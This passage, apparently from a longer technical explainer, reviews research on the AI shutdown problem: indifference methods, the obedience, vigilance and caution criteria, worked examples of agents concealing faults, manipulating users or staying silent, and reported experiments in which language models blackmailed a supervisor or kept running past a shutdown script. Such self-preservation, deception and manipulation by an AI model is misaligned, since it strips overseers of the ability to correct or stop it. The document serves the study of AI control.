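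They suggest combining this with counterfactual learning. The combined agent learns its goal through the counterfactual but has no reason to resist changes to the learning process. If the counterfactual starts to cause problems, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. This lets people intervene, though the agent won't prepare for them to do so.

| Design | What scores the first action | What governs the agent after a real request |
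|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective with an idle default | The decision about an idle machine, as if the agent acted on it | The real request |
| Counterfactual reward learning | The goal people would have set under the fixed policy | The same counterfactual goal |
| Goal recorded before deployment | The recorded goal | The recorded goal |
| Stratified indifference | The utility chosen under the default, applied to what really happens | The real request |
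| Present reward function, ignoring later changes | The present reward function | The real request |

Whether people actually resist the agent also depends on whether it obeys. A path-specific agent stops when the owner asks, so the loss of 6 units occurs only in its calculations, but that calculated loss can still lead the agent to hide the fault. An agent that follows the baseline after a real request gives the owner a reason to cut the power. The agent then has a reason to hide the fault beforehand and, once the owner has pressed the button, to keep them away from the switch.

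## What an agent indifferent to the decision still fails to do

A baseline takes away the agent's reason to influence the human's shutdown decision. But people want a shutdown button to stop an agent that is doing harm. For the button to work, the human also has to know when to press it, and stopping has to be safe. Carey and Everitt define three properties that together make the agent beneficial, and use them to test the indifference methods.

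### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Obedience, as before, means that setting the human's decision to "shut down" always stops the agent and any subagents.

A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing is worse than stopping:

E[U | what the human knows] < E[U if S = 0 | what the human knows] ⟹ H = 0.

U is the human's own utility. Both expectations use the agent's actual policy, so a human whom the agent has deceived can fail the test without being at fault. A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who always asks is vigilant no matter how little they know, and better information lets them ask less often while staying vigilant.

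An agent is cautious if E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility. This condition is meant to address agents that make themselves indispensable. If a town's electricity came to depend on the agent, switching it off would do harm, so a vigilant human might never ask it to shut down. Because the condition only constrains the average, some shutdowns of a cautious agent may still go badly.

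In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the person enjoys the conversation half the time. Continuing is worth 1 to them when they enjoy it and −1 when they don't. Stopping is always worth 0, so the chatbot is cautious whatever it does. The person asks it to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation, unless it manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite of what they want.

| What the chatbot does | Obedient? | Human vigilant? | Average utility |
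|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone and obeys | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulates the person and obeys | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Manipulates the person and does the opposite of what they ask | No | Yes | 0.5 |

In the last row, the manipulated person counts as vigilant, which looks odd. They fail to ask for shutdown when they dislike the conversation, but the chatbot reverses the request and stops anyway, so continuing is never worse than stopping under this policy.

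### What the guarantee covers

An agent that is obedient and cautious and leaves the human vigilant is beneficial, meaning that the human's average utility is at least 0. The proof, which Carey sets out in full, divides the situations the human may face into two groups. In some, continuing would be worse than stopping. A vigilant human asks for shutdown in all of these and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets the utility of a shutdown. In the others, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over both groups gives

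E[U] ≥ E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0,

and the second inequality is caution.

The factory example shows how little this standard requires. Suppose half of all faults are serious. The owner values output unit for unit, but ends up D units worse off overall if the factory runs with a serious fault. After an honest report, the owner stops the factory when the fault is serious and gets 10 otherwise, for an average of 5. If the agent conceals the fault, the owner discovers a serious fault in 10 per cent of all cases and stops the factory. In another 40 per cent, the factory runs with a serious fault, so the owner's average is 0.5 × 9 − 0.4D.

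If the owner has noticed nothing, the probability of a serious fault is 4/9. Letting the factory run is worth 5/9 × 9 − 4/9 × D, which is negative when D is above 11.25. With D = 30, an owner who lets it run isn't vigilant, so concealment fails the test. With D = 5, letting it run is worth about 2.8, so an owner who does so is vigilant. The agent also stops when asked, and stopping does no harm. Concealment therefore meets all three conditions, although the owner gets 2.5 on average instead of 5.

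Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use deception or withhold information to avoid shutdown. With D = 5 the agent does that, so the claim seems too strong. The conditions rule out only deception bad enough to make the uninformed human better off pressing the button.

They acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human has no reason to stop it as long as the combined effect is good for the human. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. The definition describes behaviour and its consequences, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't *attempt* to manipulate anyone. The behavioural definition is easier to test because it doesn't require looking inside the agent, but the result always depends on which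 human the agent is dealing with.

### Stopping without being asked

The chatbot that reverses requests benefits the human as much as the honest one does. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned because it stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment and caution together are also enough to make an agent beneficial, and they don't require constant supervision.

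The weakness is that the agent has to be right about the human. If the person becomes immune to the manipulation and starts asking for what they really want, the chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask. It keeps talking when they dislike the conversation and stops when they enjoy it, for an average of −0.5. This change in the person would not have affected an obedient chatbot that didn't manipulate them.

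Carey and Everitt consider all changes in the human's values or behaviour that don't make a vigilant human less vigilant. They prove that a policy does at least as well as immediate shutdown under every such change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This is their main argument for wanting an agent to follow instructions even when it could work out for itself what to do.

They also show when the two kinds of agent are nearly the same. Suppose a cautious agent can reliably shut itself down, doesn't do so in every case, and can never rule out that the human would be better off if it stopped. If the human asks for shutdown or isn't vigilant, such an agent can't safely continue on its own judgement. It can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and obeying the requests that actually come.

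### What the two indifference results assume

Carey and Everitt show that, for each of the two indifference methods, some penalty k for leaving anything running gives a good policy, though the conditions and guarantees differ between the methods.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The human is vigilant after every first action that maximises E[R^N given H = 1] | The human is vigilant under every top-scoring policy, for all large enough k |
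| Ability to obey | After each of those first actions, the agent can still obey the requests that occur | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Chance of each decision | Positive under every policy | No condition |
| Caution | Every possible policy is cautious | Every top-scoring policy is cautious, for all large enough k |
| What follows | The agent obeys all requests that occur | The agent obeys even requests that would never occur |

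The difference in the last row remains even though utility indifference requires every decision to have a positive chance. Suppose the owner asks for shutdown only after reports of serious faults. An agent that stops after those requests obeys every request that occurs, even if it would ignore one made after a report of a minor fault. The intervention do(H = 0) includes requests after minor faults, so only the stronger guarantee covers them. This matters if the owner changes their mind about which faults are serious.

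Causal indifference does better on every row except vigilance, which both results assume. The penalty k can ensure obedience, but no value of k makes the human better informed.

### No reason to deceive and none to inform

Appendix F of *Human Control* gives an example in which the assumption fails for both methods. In it, an agent can manipulate a human before the human decides whether to shut it down. The printed formulas, which Carey's thesis repeats, don't fit the description because they make continuing harmful to every human and make manipulated people's requests more accurate. The following version fits the description and gives the paper's result.

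Half of humans want the agent to continue. Continuing has a utility of 3 for them and −4 for the others. Without manipulation, humans ask for what they want, so their average utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A manipulated human decides as if by tossing a coin, so the agent continues for half of each group, and average utility falls to 0.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. The agent gets 1 for continuing, plus a small amount γ if it has manipulated the human.

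Under utility indifference, manipulation scores 1 + γ and honesty scores 1. Causal indifference gives the same scores, because an agent that stops when asked earns 0 in the other half of the score. The paper adds a further term, which would be correct only if stopping earned 1. Both agents therefore manipulate, however small γ is.

In this version, manipulation doesn't make shutdown less likely, since half of humans let the agent continue either way. The agent manipulates them to gain γ, as a chatbot might flatter people because flattery makes them type more. As a by-product, the manipulation destroys the link between what people want and what they ask for. Replacing the human's decision in the score with some other value can't prevent this, because the agent still gains γ by manipulating under any baseline that leaves some chance of continuing.

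The agent can also fail in a milder way, by leaving the human uninformed rather than manipulating them. Carey and Everitt note in their review of earlier work that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly. None of their worked examples covers this, but the factory example can. Suppose the agent can also say nothing about the fault, which leaves output at 10, and that writing a report uses up time worth 0.1 units. With equal weights on the two decisions, silence scores 5, an honest report 4.95 and active concealment 4.5. The agent therefore says nothing, because reporting the fault and concealing it both reduce output.

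The owner does much better with the report than with silence. If silence leaves the owner as unlikely to discover a serious fault as concealment does, and D is 30, silence is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −7 to the owner and the report is worth 4.95. Yet as long as nobody resists the agent, it scores higher for silence than for the report under all six baselines. This includes the baseline set to the decision that would follow an honest report, because the agent is then scored as if the owner had read such a report, even though the agent stayed silent.

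The failure is hard to avoid because informing people influences their decision. If an honest report would raise the chance of shutdown from 10 to 50 per cent, an indifferent agent has no reason to send it for the sake of the decision, so it needs another motive. The designer could reward the agent for filing reports, but the agent would then gain nothing from making them clear.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the requirement that an agent should not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging a shutdown may be good if it would prevent a catastrophe. This allows the agent to warn people, but it also allows the Lottery action, in which the agent arranges its own shutdown for its own purposes. A designer would still have to distinguish warnings from the Lottery action.

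An indifferent agent is equally unhelpful when a human is about to shut it down by mistake. If the human misreads a minor fault as a serious one, the agent gains nothing by correcting them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a related criticism of the gridworld agents that Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained to be neutral about the length of a game. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, a neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

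### Giving the agent a stake in the right answer

An agent that wanted the human to decide well would have a reason to inform them. The agent in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) comes close to this. It maximises the human's utility, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what the human does.

The other example in Appendix F shows how such an agent can go wrong. The human is equally likely to want shutdown, task 1 or task 2. Doing the right task is worth 1, doing the wrong one −1, and shutting down 0. An agent that leaves the human alone and does what they ask earns 2/3 on average. The agent can also manipulate the human, which adds a small bonus whenever it does a task but changes what the human asks for. One kind of human then asks for the next item on the list, so someone who wants task 2 asks for shutdown. Another kind asks for the item two places along.

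If the agent knows which kind of human it faces, it can decode the request and also collect the bonus, earning about 0.73 when the bonus is 0.1. This agent starts task 2 when the human asks for shutdown. If it is wrong about the human, it does only wrong tasks and its average falls to −0.6, which is worse than shutting down. (The printed formula has a bonus of 1, which would make a wrong guess harmless and doesn't match the loss the paper describes.) The obedient agent earns 2/3 from both kinds of human without needing to tell them apart.

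*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more hopeful about agents of this type. It argues that a request to stop is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about disasters should become more willing to shut down. This is a good argument about agents that understand the request, but a designer who could be sure of that understanding would have much less need for a shutdown button. In the example, the agent updates on the request as it should and still does the wrong thing, because it is wrong about what the request means.

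### Writing the requirements into the problem

Carey and Everitt's own proposal is to stop hoping that the right objective will produce the three properties and to impose them directly. The agent maximises the expected value of some utility function R, but chooses only among policies that satisfy

- P(human vigilant) = 1,
- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,
- E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

If any policy satisfies all three constraints, the chosen policy does too, and it is therefore beneficial. The proof takes one line because the constraints are the definition. A constrained agent would also refuse the backup copy however much extra output it allowed, whereas a causally indifferent agent would accept it if the gain were large enough.

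In the factory with D = 30, the constraints rule out Conceal and Silence because both leave the owner's vigilance broken, and Backup because it can't obey. With these ruled out, Report beats Lottery by 5 to 1 in average output, so the agent now has a reason to write its report.

But the constrained agent isn't indifferent to the human's decision. If R is ordinary output, the agent still prefers that the owner let it run, and it will sway the owner as far as the constraints allow. With D = 5 they allow concealment, which averages 8.1 units against 5 for an honest report, so the agent hides the fault. A designer could prevent this by having the agent maximise an indifferent score under the same constraints. Report would then beat Conceal by 5 to 4.5, as before. Combining the methods helps here because the baseline removes the gain from concealment and the constraint makes the agent report when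 silence would be dangerous.

The obvious objection is that vigilance and caution both contain U, the human's true utility. Nobody can write U down, which is why people want a shutdown button. With U in hand, a designer could simply build an agent that maximises it. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and agree that an algorithm needing U as an input would not be a satisfactory solution. (They add in a footnote that the constraints might still be useful if the human's values later changed.)

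They reply that the definitions give other methods a target. Several existing techniques aim at something close to vigilance without full knowledge of U. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or designers could train the agent to spell out its plan's consequences. Indifference methods could remove the incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could catch any remaining lies. To encourage caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects. Obedience doesn't involve U, but the agent has to understand what shutdown is. That is simple for a machine with a plug and much harder for one that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

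The reply is stronger than it first looks, because specifying the constraints requires knowing much less than the whole of U. In the factory, the designer has to know whether the owner would lose more than 11.25 units from a serious fault, and any larger loss gives the same answer. A rough estimate may therefore be enough for foreseen dangers. When a danger is unforeseen, an agent that could recognize that the human was failing to request a necessary shutdown would also know that the shutdown was necessary, and could stop without waiting to be asked. If it can't recognize this, it can't enforce the constraint. Carey and Everitt's guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1, so they expect some existing methods to fall short. They leave open how close to 1 is enough.

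### Shutdown experiments on language models

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews several experiments that tested whether language models try to change a shutdown decision and whether they comply with one.

The best-known case of influence comes from an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Claude 4. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the causal diagram, the blackmail acts on H, so a baseline should remove the incentive for this kind of behaviour.

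Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models for obedience by giving them a series of maths problems and having them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

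When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, though Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the strengthened request also explained how to shut down, which was to keep running the same command. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

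*Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that these results are weak evidence about catastrophic cases, because the task was harmless and most of the trouble came from one model. They are also weak evidence about incentives, since a model that continues because it misunderstood the request looks the same in the first condition as one that continues in order to finish its task. The effect of clearer wording suggests that misunderstanding explains much of the result, and a baseline would not prevent misunderstanding.

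The review doesn't describe any of the models in these shutdown tests as trained with an indifference baseline. Hudson's coding test comes closest, but it only described the transformed goal in a prompt. To learn what a baseline does to a language model, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one rewarded according to the real shutdown decision and the other according to a substitute. They would then have to count how often each copy lies or threatens and how often it volunteers bad news about its own work, because an indifferent model could rarely lie or threaten and still fail to volunteer bad news.
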